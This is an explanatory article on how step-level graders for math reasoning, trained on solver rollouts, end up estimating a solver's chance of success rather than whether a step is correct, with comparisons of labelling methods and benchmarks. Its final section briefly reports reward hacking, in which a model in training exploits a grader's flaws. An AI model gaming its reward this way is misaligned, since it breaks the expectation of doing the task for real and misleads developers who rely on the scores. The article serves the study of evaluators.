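# Evaluators that judge the actor's competence instead of the action's correctness

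## Being right and being likely to succeed

Machine learning often relies on one system to score the work of another. For example, a language model writes out a solution to a math problem and a second model grades it, or an agent proposes to delete a file and a monitor decides whether to allow it. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers, to cut off unpromising lines of reasoning early, and to train the model that did the work. The system that gives the scores is the *evaluator*, and the system whose steps it scores is the *actor*. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, an actor's way of choosing steps is called a *policy*.

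People usually use an evaluator to learn whether a step is right, but many evaluators instead estimate whether the actor that took the step will eventually succeed, or whether the actor seems capable. These estimates often agree with correctness, because sound steps tend to lead to success and capable actors tend to be right. They diverge from it when the actor changes. A sharp chess opening may be a good choice for a grandmaster but a poor one for a beginner who cannot handle the resulting positions, so a score learned from grandmasters' games is a bad guide for the beginner. An evaluator is *policy-relative* when its score for the same step depends on the actor in this way.

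### What makes a step correct

A step is correct if it is valid given the problem and the steps before it, no matter who took it. If a line of algebra follows from the line above, it is correct whether a schoolchild or a professor wrote it.

Anyone who collects labels has to define them exactly. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared supervising a model's final answers with supervising its steps on grade-school word problems. They asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect, or one after which nobody could reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". They counted every step before the mistake as correct, and every step from there on as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, worked with harder problems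 and gave annotators three labels: positive for correct and reasonable steps, negative for incorrect or unreasonable ones, and neutral for ambiguous ones, such as a valid step that is a poor idea. They used no labels past the first wrong step.

These conventions sometimes disagree. Suppose a solver makes a mistake in line 3 and then draws a valid inference from it in line 4. Line 4 follows from the steps before it, but the rule that Uesato and colleagues used marks it incorrect. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, avoid the problem by asking only where the first error lies, because correctness can become ambiguous after it. Conventions also differ on gaps in an argument. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and treats the first unjustified step as the error. ProcessBench, a common test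 of whether graders can find the first error in a solution, counts a missing justification only if it damages the solution's validity. So step correctness depends somewhat on the labelling rule, but under any given rule, the same line gets the same label no matter who wrote it.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished solution. Outcome labels are easy to collect when a program can check the final answer, but step labels traditionally needed people. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels. They then tested both kinds of model on recent science and mathematics exam questions, having each model pick one of 100 attempted solutions for each question. The process model's pick was right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%, though the two models had different training sets.

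### Success probability

An evaluator can judge a step by how often some actor gets the right result when it continues from the half-finished work, instead of checking whether the step is valid. The *success probability* is the chance that a given actor, continuing from a given point, ends with a correct result. The definitions below follow *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). Let s be a position (the problem together with the steps so far), a the next step, and π the actor.

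- V^π(s) is the probability that π, continuing from s, ends with a correct result.
- Q^π(s, a) is the probability that π ends with a correct result if the next step is a and π continues from there.
- Adv^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the *advantage* of the step, or its *progress*: how much taking a changes π's chances.

Reinforcement learning defines V and Q more generally, as expected total reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise, expected reward equals the probability of success. V is the average of Q over the steps π might take next, so the advantage compares a step with π's average next step. In a written solution, a step only adds a line to the page, so Q for a step equals V at the position just after it.

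Researchers can estimate V by running the actor many times. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) did this with failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. It cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations (*rollouts*) from each cut. In the plotted attempts, the share of correct continuations is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. Those shares are estimates of V for Qwen3-4B. The symbol carries the superscript π because a different model continuing from the same cuts would produce different shares. A step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it, so a symbol for correctness, such as c(s, a), needs no superscript.

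The literature does not consistently use different names for judging whether a step is correct and estimating whether the actor will succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, clearly distinguish a process reward model, which judges the current step, from a *value model*, which predicts future success. They add that training a process reward model on estimated success builds the principles of a value model into it. Gadetsky and colleagues note that published work uses "process reward model" in both senses. For agents that carry out tasks, *AgentPRM* (2025) includes expected future success in its definition of a process reward. Setlur and colleagues argue that correctness is the wrong thing to reward if the aim is to make an actor solve more problems. Estimating success is therefore legitimate, but it becomes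 a problem when someone treats the estimate as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

Outcome reward models can be misread in the same way. They learn from finished solutions but can also score unfinished ones. Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) point out in *GLoRe* that the score of an unfinished solution approximates V for the student model that generated the training solutions. If that student nearly always fails at division, the outcome model gives a division problem a low score before the student has written anything. Someone who uses the low score to locate a mistake will wrongly conclude that the student has already made one.

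Uesato and colleagues, however, found that reward models trained only on final answers gave step scores that agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels used to train them. They warned that this might be specific to their dataset of grade-school problems. Havrilla and colleagues offer a possible reason, which is that agreement improves with larger student models and easier tasks, where a student that has made no mistake yet will probably reach the right answer.

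### Three partial solutions

Take the problem of adding up 1·2 + 2·3 + 3·4 and so on to 20·21. The answer is 3,080. Three attempts stop partway.

Solution A correctly states that 3k(k+1) equals k(k+1)(k+2) − (k−1)k(k+1). Almost all the terms now cancel in the sum, and a solver who sees this can finish in one line, but seeing it takes some skill. Solution B starts to split each product into simpler pieces but writes k(k+1) = k² − k, which has the wrong sign. Solution C lists the first four products, 2, 6, 12 and 20, which total 40, and has sixteen more to add. A weak solver and a strong solver each continue from all three. The percentages are illustrative.

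| Partial solution | Is the step correct? | Weak solver succeeds | Strong solver succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but demanding | Yes | 20% | 95% |
| B: sign error | No | 5% | 90% |
| C: correct but plodding | Yes | 60% | 92% |

The weak solver does best from C and the strong solver from A, so a grader trained on the weak solver's results would steer a search towards C, and one trained on the strong solver's would steer it towards A. Both lines are correct and the graders disagree because the solvers differ, so checking the algebra further won't settle which grader is right.

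B is more worrying. The strong solver corrects the wrong sign and gets the right answer nine times in ten, so B scores two points below C and five below A. Measuring the difference between B and C with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,600 continuations from each. Even then, a two-point gap would be little evidence of an error, because A and C, which are both correct, differ by three.

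The weak solver shows the error more clearly, but most of the spread in its scores reflects difficulty. Its scores for A and B differ by 15 points, while its scores for A and C differ by 40. A pass mark chosen for one solver also doesn't work for the other, because the strong solver's 90% for the wrong step is higher than either of the weak solver's scores for a correct one.

Advantages have the same problem, because a correct step can lower an actor's chance of success. Suppose that before any of these steps the weak solver would have succeeded 40% of the time and the strong solver 91%. Solution A's correct step then has an advantage of −20 points for the weak solver and +4 for the strong one.

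Repairs like those that raise B's score do happen. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that several models were given errors planted in their reasoning, and all of them sometimes recovered, at differing rates. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies such recoveries as a way a wrong step can get a positive label.

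*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) presents Q more favorably, with a theorem that success probabilities rise along a run of correct steps and fall along a run of wrong ones, with a marked gap between the two. The example partly fits the theorem, since both solvers do worst from B. But a result like this has to assume something about how the solver behaves, because the definition of Q includes no such assumption. If the weak solver caught an obvious mistake and went on to succeed three times in ten, that wrong step would score 30%, higher than A.

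### Why a perfect actor does not help

One way to try to remove the effect of actors' differing skills is to use the success probability of an imagined actor with no weaknesses, which the literature writes V*. Havrilla and colleagues use an optimal policy that can solve the task from any logically valid intermediate position. V* is then 1 for a partial solution with no mistakes and 0 for one that already contains a mistake that will result in a wrong final answer, so it looks much like a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the actor.

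But a perfect actor given solution B would see the wrong sign, cross out the line and carry on. If the actor can always backtrack, no mistake has to result in a wrong final answer, and V* is 1 for A, B, C and even a page of gibberish. Every unfinished attempt gets the same score, so the score carries no information about correctness. The advantage carries none either, because it is always 1 − 1 = 0.

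The scores become nearly equal well before the actor is perfect. Setlur and colleagues consider an actor that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. Its success probability is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the probability of success on a single attempt. With eight attempts, the weak solver succeeds 83% of the time from A, 34% from B and more than 99% from C. With a hundred attempts, it succeeds 99.4% of the time from B, the sign error. The strong solver in the table already gets most of the way to that level with one attempt.

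One remedy is to forbid backtracking, as the annotation rule of Uesato and colleagues does with the phrase "without undoing that step". A perfect actor that must build on every line already written cannot rescue B. But the score then measures how likely a perfect actor is to succeed under an odd restriction, and somebody has to decide what counts as undoing a line, which is close to deciding what counts as an error.

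Even with the restriction, V* and step correctness sometimes differ. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a correct step that follows a mistake has a V* of 0. Conversely, V* stays at 1 after a false remark that nothing later depends on, because the actor can ignore the remark and still reach the solution. This may be why the annotation rule lists incorrect information separately from steps that prevent the actor from reaching the solution.

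V* does better in settings where backtracking is impossible. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal value function for Lean proofs that rises along an error-free stretch and drops to zero after the first error. This requires an explicit assumption that the first error carries through to the rest of the proof. Agents that act on real systems can also take irreversible actions, such as sending a message. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of 129 situations in which an agent has already made an error, includes errors that provably have no complete fix. V* would fall below 1 after one of those errors, which would usefully indicate that the damage is permanent. But a wrong step that the agent could reverse would still score the same as a right one.

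Actual agents recover from errors much less reliably than the perfect backtracker. The best model on *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs unaided and in 27% when it had a repair plan. An actual agent's probability of success therefore falls after many errors, and how far it falls depends on how well the agent notices and repairs those errors.

### Two older examples

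Cliff walking is a textbook example in reinforcement learning in which two respectable methods assign different values to the same steps because they assume different actors. A walker crosses a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. The walker loses one point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. In the version in *LEARN_CW_Script* (Weatherwax, 2007), the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, and the cliff fills columns 2 to 11. The shortest route runs along the row just above the cliff, so it passes through ten squares where one step down is a fall.

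The walker is still learning, so it moves at random one time in ten to keep exploring. A quarter of random moves go down, so the chance of falling from any one edge square is 2.5%, and the chance of falling somewhere along the ten edge squares is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. The edge route takes 13 moves and the route along the top row takes 17, so the edge route saves four points but carries that 22% risk of losing 100.

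The Q-learning method values each step as if the walker will take the best available step every time from then on. Such a walker never slips, so Q-learning learns the path along the edge. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) values each step by what the walker actually does next, including random moves, so it learns the longer path away from the cliff. The Q-learning walker collects less reward during training because it keeps falling off.

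Whether stepping onto the edge is a good move depends on whether the walker makes random moves. Q-learning correctly finds Q*, the values for a walker that makes none, and SARSA correctly finds Q^π, the values for the walker being trained, which does make them. Someone who plans to switch off the random moves after training should want the edge path, and someone who will deploy the walker as it is should want the other path. If the random moves gradually die away during training, both methods learn the edge path.

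A medical case shows the danger of acting on a score of this kind. In the mid-1990s a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the project's doctors thought asthmatics probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. The prediction was accurate for patients under the usual care, which corresponds to the policy here. A hospital that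 used the score to send asthmatics home would have removed the cause of their low risk. The project set aside its neural networks, the most accurate models it had, because nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and it learned the same asthma rule.

### Two routes to policy-relativity

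An evaluator can become policy-relative through its training target. If the labels record whether some actor went on to succeed, an evaluator that learns them perfectly will predict that actor's success. Mathematics graders become policy-relative in this way when their step labels come from a solver's completions. More data will not change this, since the score is already accurate for the solver that produced the labels. The score becomes inaccurate when a different solver continues the work. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* that a grader trained on a strong policy's success rates overestimates a weaker policy's chances.

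The other way an evaluator can learn to judge competence is from its input, even if the labels record only correctness. This happens when the input contains an *authorship cue*, meaning anything that hints at who produced the work, such as a name, a fluent style, or a place in the conversation. Capable authors are right more often, so the cue helps predict correctness, and training rewards the evaluator for relying on it. The same line of algebra can then get a higher score when the cue suggests a more capable author.

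Suppose someone adds a note saying that a professor wrote the line with the sign error in solution B. An evaluator that has learned only the strong solver's success rates, and ignores such notes, will score the line as before, because the solver it depends on is fixed in its training data. An evaluator that relies on authorship cues may raise its score. Developers design some evaluators to do both, training them to predict success and also giving them a description of the actor as input.

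## Mathematics graders trained on a solver's completions

Many developers avoid paying people to label steps by deriving the labels from final answers. They have a solver continue several times from each step, then train a grader on how often the solver reaches the correct answer, as if that showed whether the step was correct. In mathematics, people can also label the same steps by hand, so researchers can measure how much the two kinds of label differ.

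### From rollouts to step labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later work. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that values a position by playing on from it many times. The procedure has four stages.

1. A model writes a solution to a problem whose answer is known, and a program splits the solution into steps.
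2. The program cuts the solution after one step and gives everything up to the cut to a second model, the *completer*.
3. The completer writes K continuations, and the program compares each final answer with the known one.
4. The program turns the K results into a label for the step, then moves on to the next step.

The last stage can produce two kinds of label. The *soft label* is the share of the K rollouts that succeed, which estimates Q^π, where π is the completer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K, the probability that the completer succeeds at least once in K attempts. Both labels depend on the completer, and the hard label also depends on K.

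Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step, which became the usual number. The table applies the hard label to the three partial solutions from the background, with the weak solver as the completer. Each figure is the chance that the step is labeled "correct".

| Partial solution | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but demanding | 20% | 59% | 83% | 99.9% |
| B: sign error | 5% | 19% | 34% | 81% |
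| C: correct but plodding | 60% | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With eight rollouts, the weak completer marks the sign error correct about a third of the time and marks the correct step in A wrong one time in six. The strong completer, which recovers from B nine times in ten, would mark B wrong only once in a hundred million tries. It gives all three solutions the same label, so a grader trained on its labels learns nothing about the sign error.

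Adding rollouts improves hard labels only up to a point. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of steps like A and steps like B. The weak completer's hard labels are right 70% of the time with four rollouts, 75% with eight and 60% with 32. Accuracy eventually falls because each extra rollout gives the completer another chance to recover from an error. Wang and colleagues found a similar decline when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Their best completer's hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time with four rollouts, but agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives.

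Soft labels do not get worse in this way, and in the same check they moved closer to the human labels as K increased. But extra rollouts only make a soft label a more precise estimate of the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer. The strong completer's soft label for the sign error settles at 0.9, and the weak completer's label for the correct step in A settles at 0.2.

Wang and colleagues also compared completers with different training. One that had not seen the test questions during training gave much worse labels, and they concluded that completers should learn the questions in advance. That is sensible advice for getting better labels, but the comparison also shows that the labels depend on the completer's training, since they changed even though the steps were the same.

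Despite these faults, the grader beat both majority voting and an outcome model on two standard test sets when choosing among 256 solutions. On the harder set it also beat a grader trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Wang and colleagues attributed this second result to having four times as much data, drawn from solvers more like the ones under test. They acknowledged that their labels were noisy and said the effect of the noise was still undetermined.

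### False positives and false negatives

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie and colleagues assume that a step's correctness should depend on the written solution and not on the solver. They sort errors in rollout labels into two kinds. A false positive is a wrong step labelled correct because the completer fixes it and reaches the right answer. A false negative is a correct step labelled wrong because the completer makes a mistake later.

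For example, a grader trained on rollout labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, though 481 is 13 × 37. The step came from a solution that had to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The grader gave 40.3 to a step in another solution that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

To see how common such errors are, Xie and colleagues had seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family label steps from the test portion of PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released. They compared the hard labels with the human ones. The highest raw agreement was only 66.5%. They also report F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. F1 was 0.698 for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.521 for a general-purpose model with 7 billion, and 0.549 for a general-purpose model with 32 billion, so a larger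 completer did not always produce better labels.

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that larger completers labelled better. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two findings, arguing that rollout labels are best when the completer's skill matches the problem's difficulty. A completer that is too weak fails from every starting point, and one that is too strong succeeds even from a wrong step. In 2023 the main problem may have been that completers were too weak, which a larger model fixes. Recent completers are good enough at school and competition problems that self-correction matters more.

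Ding and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, whose 3,400 solutions carry human labels for the first error. They ran four completers with eight rollouts per step, and treated the first step from which no rollout succeeded as the completer's guess at the first error. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch to measure its success rate, which is V^π at the start of the problem. Guesses that came too early were concentrated on problems the completer usually failed. Guesses that came too late clustered on problems the completer usually solved for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the more capable of the two models they discuss in detail, but were spread more evenly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted 51.8% of the Qwen model's labelled samples as noisy, and 56.2% of the Llama model's.

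The errors in the labels therefore depend on how good the completer is at the problem, and a grader can learn that pattern along with whatever the labels record about correctness.

### Repairing the labels

Xie and colleagues first address the false positives. They use a separate language model to check whether any later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step, even though its final answer is right. The table shows F1 against the human labels before and after this check, which was done with a 7-billion-parameter model.

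| Completer | Plain hard labels | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Mathematics, 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| General, 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| General, 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| General, 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.549 | 0.680 |

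All seven completers improve, and the gap between the best and the worst shrinks from 0.177 to 0.051. If self-correction accounts for much of the difference between completers, removing it should narrow the gap, so the narrowing is better evidence for the diagnosis than the higher scores are.

The second repair deals with false negatives, which are harder to spot because a rollout that goes wrong later doesn't show that the earlier step was correct. Xie and colleagues train a grader on the checked labels, then use it to relabel its training data. Where the grader's score differs from a label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score. They retrain and repeat, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

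They then tested the graders on ProcessBench. It also uses an F1 score, but here F1 is the harmonic mean of how often the grader finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it finds no error in a sound one. The grader trained on plain rollout labels scored 30.4 out of 100, the one trained on checked labels 44.3, and the one trained with both repairs 57.4. On the solution that treats 481 as prime, the score for the wrong step fell from 88.9 to 35.8.

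The gain is large, but the argument for the second repair is weaker. Xie and colleagues say that once the check has removed most of the noise, a strong disagreement between grader and label is more likely due to a bad label than a bad grader. Yet the checked labels from the completer they used agreed with the human labels only 69% of the time. Relabelling can correct accidental errors, such as when a completer happens to fail eight times on an easy step. But if a completer consistently fails on a whole class of correct steps, the grader will have learned to agree with the wrong labels, and relabelling won't fix them.

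Ding and colleagues adjust for the completer's skill by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate on the problem and capping the result at 1. In the running example, the weak solver had a 40% chance of success before any of the three steps and the strong solver 91%. After division, the weak solver's labels for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.13 and 1, and the strong solver's are 1, 0.99 and 1. The division adjusts for a problem that is hard for the completer throughout, but not for a single step that is hard for the completer, as in A, or for an error that the completer repairs, as in B.

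They therefore combine it with two other measures. They keep only problems that the completer usually solves, which removes most of the early guesses. And because the guessed error tends to come a step or two after the real one, they use the divided soft labels for the two steps before the guess instead of marking those steps as fully correct. Together these cut the noise from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen one. Qwen is the stronger completer, so its noisier labels are to be expected if the remaining noise comes from self-correction.

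The SCAN grader trained on data from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench, and the one trained with additional data from two other completers averaged 59.1. A comparable grader trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5. But on problems from OlympiadBench, one of the harder subsets, the grader trained on human labels correctly passed 87% of sound solutions, while the better SCAN grader passed 48%. The SCAN grader made up for this by catching more of the errors.

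### The same grader with three kinds of label

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran the most direct comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as a grader several times, with labels from different sources. One version was trained on rollout labels for 860,000 solutions. Another was trained on the same solutions, but with labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step. A third was trained on 264,000 human-labeled samples from PRM800K.

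Each grader was tested on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, where it scores eight solutions to a problem and the top-scoring one counts as the answer. The best-of-8 figures below are averages over seven test sets. The last two columns show how often the grader passed a sound solution, first on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and then on OlympiadBench.

| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy | Sound solutions passed, GSM8K | Sound solutions passed, OlympiadBench |
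|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% | 91.2% | 41.3% |
| Model judge | 46.5 | 65.3% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% | 95.3% | 87.3% |

The grader trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. Its comparison with the grader trained on rollouts is imperfect because the two datasets contain different problems and solutions. The comparison between rollouts and the model judge doesn't have this flaw, and labels from the judge, which reads the steps, still beat labels from rollouts, which complete them, by 6.4 points.

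The last column suggests that the rollout-trained grader had learned to predict the completer's chance of success. It passed nine in ten sound solutions to easy problems, but reported an error in well over half of the sound solutions to olympiad problems. A completer often fails on an olympiad problem even from a correct partial solution, so a grader that predicts its success will give low scores to sound but difficult work, like the correct step in A. The other two graders' accuracy on sound solutions fell much less as the problems got harder. A rollout-trained grader that Zhang and colleagues trained on the data from *Math-Shepherd* erred in the opposite direction, passing 94% of the sound olympiad solutions but finding the first error in only 7% of the flawed ones.

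Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the three graders in the opposite order. Only one percentage point separates first from last, and taking the most common of the eight answers, with no grader, scored 66.2%, so these results don't show that rollout labels are better for choosing answers. But a developer who looked only at best-of-8 accuracy would have seen no problem with the rollout labels.

### Why best-of-N hid the fault

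Best-of-N checks only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer, but a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach that answer. In *ProcessBench* (2024), human annotators looked at solutions with correct final answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, a set of competition questions, 32.2% for OlympiadBench, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A grader that correctly marks such a solution down gets no credit under best-of-N, and it loses credit if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

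Zhang and colleagues tested graders on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but end with the right answer. Averaged across the four subsets, the public *Math-Shepherd* grader located the error in 13.9% of them, their own model trained on the same data in 3.8%, and the grader trained on human labels in 38.2%. Training on rollouts gives a grader little basis for rejecting these solutions, because its labels came from completers that also reached the right answer from wrong steps.

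The scores also come to depend more on the final answer. To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores, usually by taking the lowest or multiplying them, so the lowest score matters most. For four publicly released graders, including the one from *Math-Shepherd*, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually just states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. In practice, these graders often worked as outcome models.

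The definition of success probability explains why they can do this so well. Once a solution is finished, the completer has nothing left to do, so V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last step is therefore the only one whose rollout label doesn't depend on the completer's skill, and it matters most for picking a right answer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend ranking solutions by the last step's score if the grader learned from rollouts. Multiplying the step scores makes sense when each gives that step's own chance of being correct, but not when each is a success probability, which already takes the rest of the solution into account, because multiplying then counts the same risk many times. In their main comparison, the last step's score worked best for rollout-trained graders and worst for the others. Their fuller results are less uniform. For their own model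 trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data, the last step's score gave 65.4% and the product 64.3%, but for the public *Math-Shepherd* grader, the last step's score gave 64.1% and the product 64.2%.

Ranking by the last step can make very different graders look the same. When Gadetsky and colleagues ranked this way with ten graders on three test sets, all ten picked the right answer between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. The rate was 60.4% for the *Math-Shepherd* grader, which scores 31.5 on ProcessBench, and 60.6% for the grader that Zhang and colleagues eventually released, which scores 73.5.

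The best-of-N and error-finding tests sometimes agree. The repairs by Xie and colleagues improved error-finding and also raised best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, measured with a larger solver and the average of the step scores. Their unrepaired grader did worse than taking the solver's single most likely answer, which was right 72.7% of the time. So best-of-N can reveal bad step labels, but a good result is weak evidence that the labels are sound.

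### Keeping only the labels that agree

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues required two kinds of evidence. In *consensus filtering*, they locate the first error in each solution twice, once with rollouts and once with a model judge, and keep the solution in the training data only if the two results agree. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A grader trained on these was clearly better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and it matched the one trained on all the judge's labels.

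The two methods complement each other because they tend to fail for different reasons. A completer can fix the sign error in B and reach the right answer, but a judge that reads the line can see that the sign is wrong. A judge may accept a plausible step from which no rollout reaches the right answer. The filter can't catch cases where both methods fail, such as when a mistake is subtle enough for the judge to overlook and minor enough for the completer to work around.

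Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels worked much better after it. Zhang and colleagues explain that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step blurs the distinction the grader is supposed to learn. They also found that the graders got worse when a step needed more than one successful completion out of eight to be labeled correct. A stricter rule catches more incorrect steps that the solver later repaired, but it also rejects more correct steps that are hard to continue from.

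They trained the graders they released on a larger set of 1.5 million filtered solutions. These graders scored 73.5 on ProcessBench at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. Ding and colleagues point out that much of this performance comes from the judge, because the smaller grader learns the judge's ability to find errors. Ding and colleagues' own cleaned rollout labels also improved the score. When they combined rollout labels with a judge's labels in the same way, 100,000 samples gave a score of 52.5 with ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 with cleaned ones.

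A grader can also estimate correctness and future success separately. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rollout-labelled graders as essentially value models and introduces a grader with two outputs. One is trained on a language model's judgments of whether each step is correct, and the other on estimates of future success. On a benchmark of step errors, a grader trained only on correctness was better at finding early errors and one trained only on success was better at finding late ones, plausibly because a solver has more room to repair an early mistake. The combined grader beat both at every stage. It also chose better answers, averaging 68.3% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 66.3% for both a correctness grader and a *Math-Shepherd* grader.

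### Whether correctness really is independent of the actor

All of these criticisms rely on the assumption that a step's correctness is a matter of fact and is the same for every solver. This assumption is safest up to the first error. Annotators follow different conventions for later steps, as described in the background, and most of the work discussed here avoids deciding whether those steps are correct. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, delete every step after the first one labelled wrong.

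In the example with 481, the solution follows its false claim by adding the smallest and largest factors it has found, writing 3 + 481 = 484. The addition is correct. The rollout-trained grader gave this step 61.5, and the grader with both repairs gave it 28.7, which Xie and colleagues count as an improvement because the penalty for the earlier error carries forward. Their grader therefore judges whether the whole solution so far is sound, not whether this line follows from the one before. The answer to either question doesn't depend on who wrote the solution, but two graders can disagree about a step simply because their developers chose different questions.

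Grading is harder when a model explores and backtracks, trying an idea, finding that it fails and going back within one written solution. Ding and colleagues reproduce a solution that looks for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)². It first tries a = b = c, finds that a would have to be the cube root of 3, and rules the case out. Their human check marks this step as correct even though it leads nowhere, because everything it states is true. If the solution had asserted that a = b = c and withdrawn the claim three lines later, the usual rule would have marked that step wrong. The repair by Xie and colleagues would also have penalized it, because a later step explicitly reverses it.

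Remarks such as "this is probably prime, let me check later" fall between those two cases. Whether such a remark is an error depends on whether it is read as a claim or a plan, and labelling rules written for tidy solutions don't settle this. A rule that covers these remarks can still be independent of the actor if annotators apply it only to what is written. It stops being independent if they excuse a loose remark from a solver that usually checks its work but penalize the same remark from one that doesn't. The premise therefore holds for solutions written as a straight line of argument, which provide nearly all of the evidence above, but it holds for long exploratory reasoning only once someone has defined what counts as asserting a step.

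### Step-level graders in late 2026

Graders of this type have improved slowly at finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) introduces a training method that improves an ordinary supervised grader by 9.2% on ProcessBench. A grader trained this way also beats the one that Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025 on the MATH subset, but the older grader still has the best overall result in the paper's comparison. The paper attributes that result to large-scale step supervision and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important. A grader trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly.

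General reasoning models can also grade a solution by reading it and commenting on it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, well above their best grader. But small graders are much faster. Ding and colleagues found that their grader processed 44 solutions a second, while a reasoning model of the same size processed one every two seconds.

Developers have mostly stopped using step graders to train models. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, October 2026) says the mainstream approach is to compare a group of solutions to the same problem and reward each according to its final answer. One reason for the shift is that a model in training can learn to exploit a grader's flaws, which is known as reward hacking. Good labels do not prevent this. When Gadetsky and colleagues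 trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a grader that had learned from human labels, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Training against a grader that had learned without any labels lasted the whole run, although that grader is weaker than the best supervised graders at locating errors. They conclude that a grader's accuracy at finding errors only partly indicates how useful it is.

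Rewarding only the final answer brings back the problem of right answers from bad reasoning. Qian and colleagues measured how often this happens by cutting off the last tenth of a model's reasoning and letting the same model finish again. When a short solution to a hard problem had originally ended in the right answer, the new ending was right only about 74% of the time, so some of the original answers were lucky guesses. They therefore replace the reward for each attempt with the average success of eight such continuations. With this change, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 95.4% on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 91.5% for the standard method.

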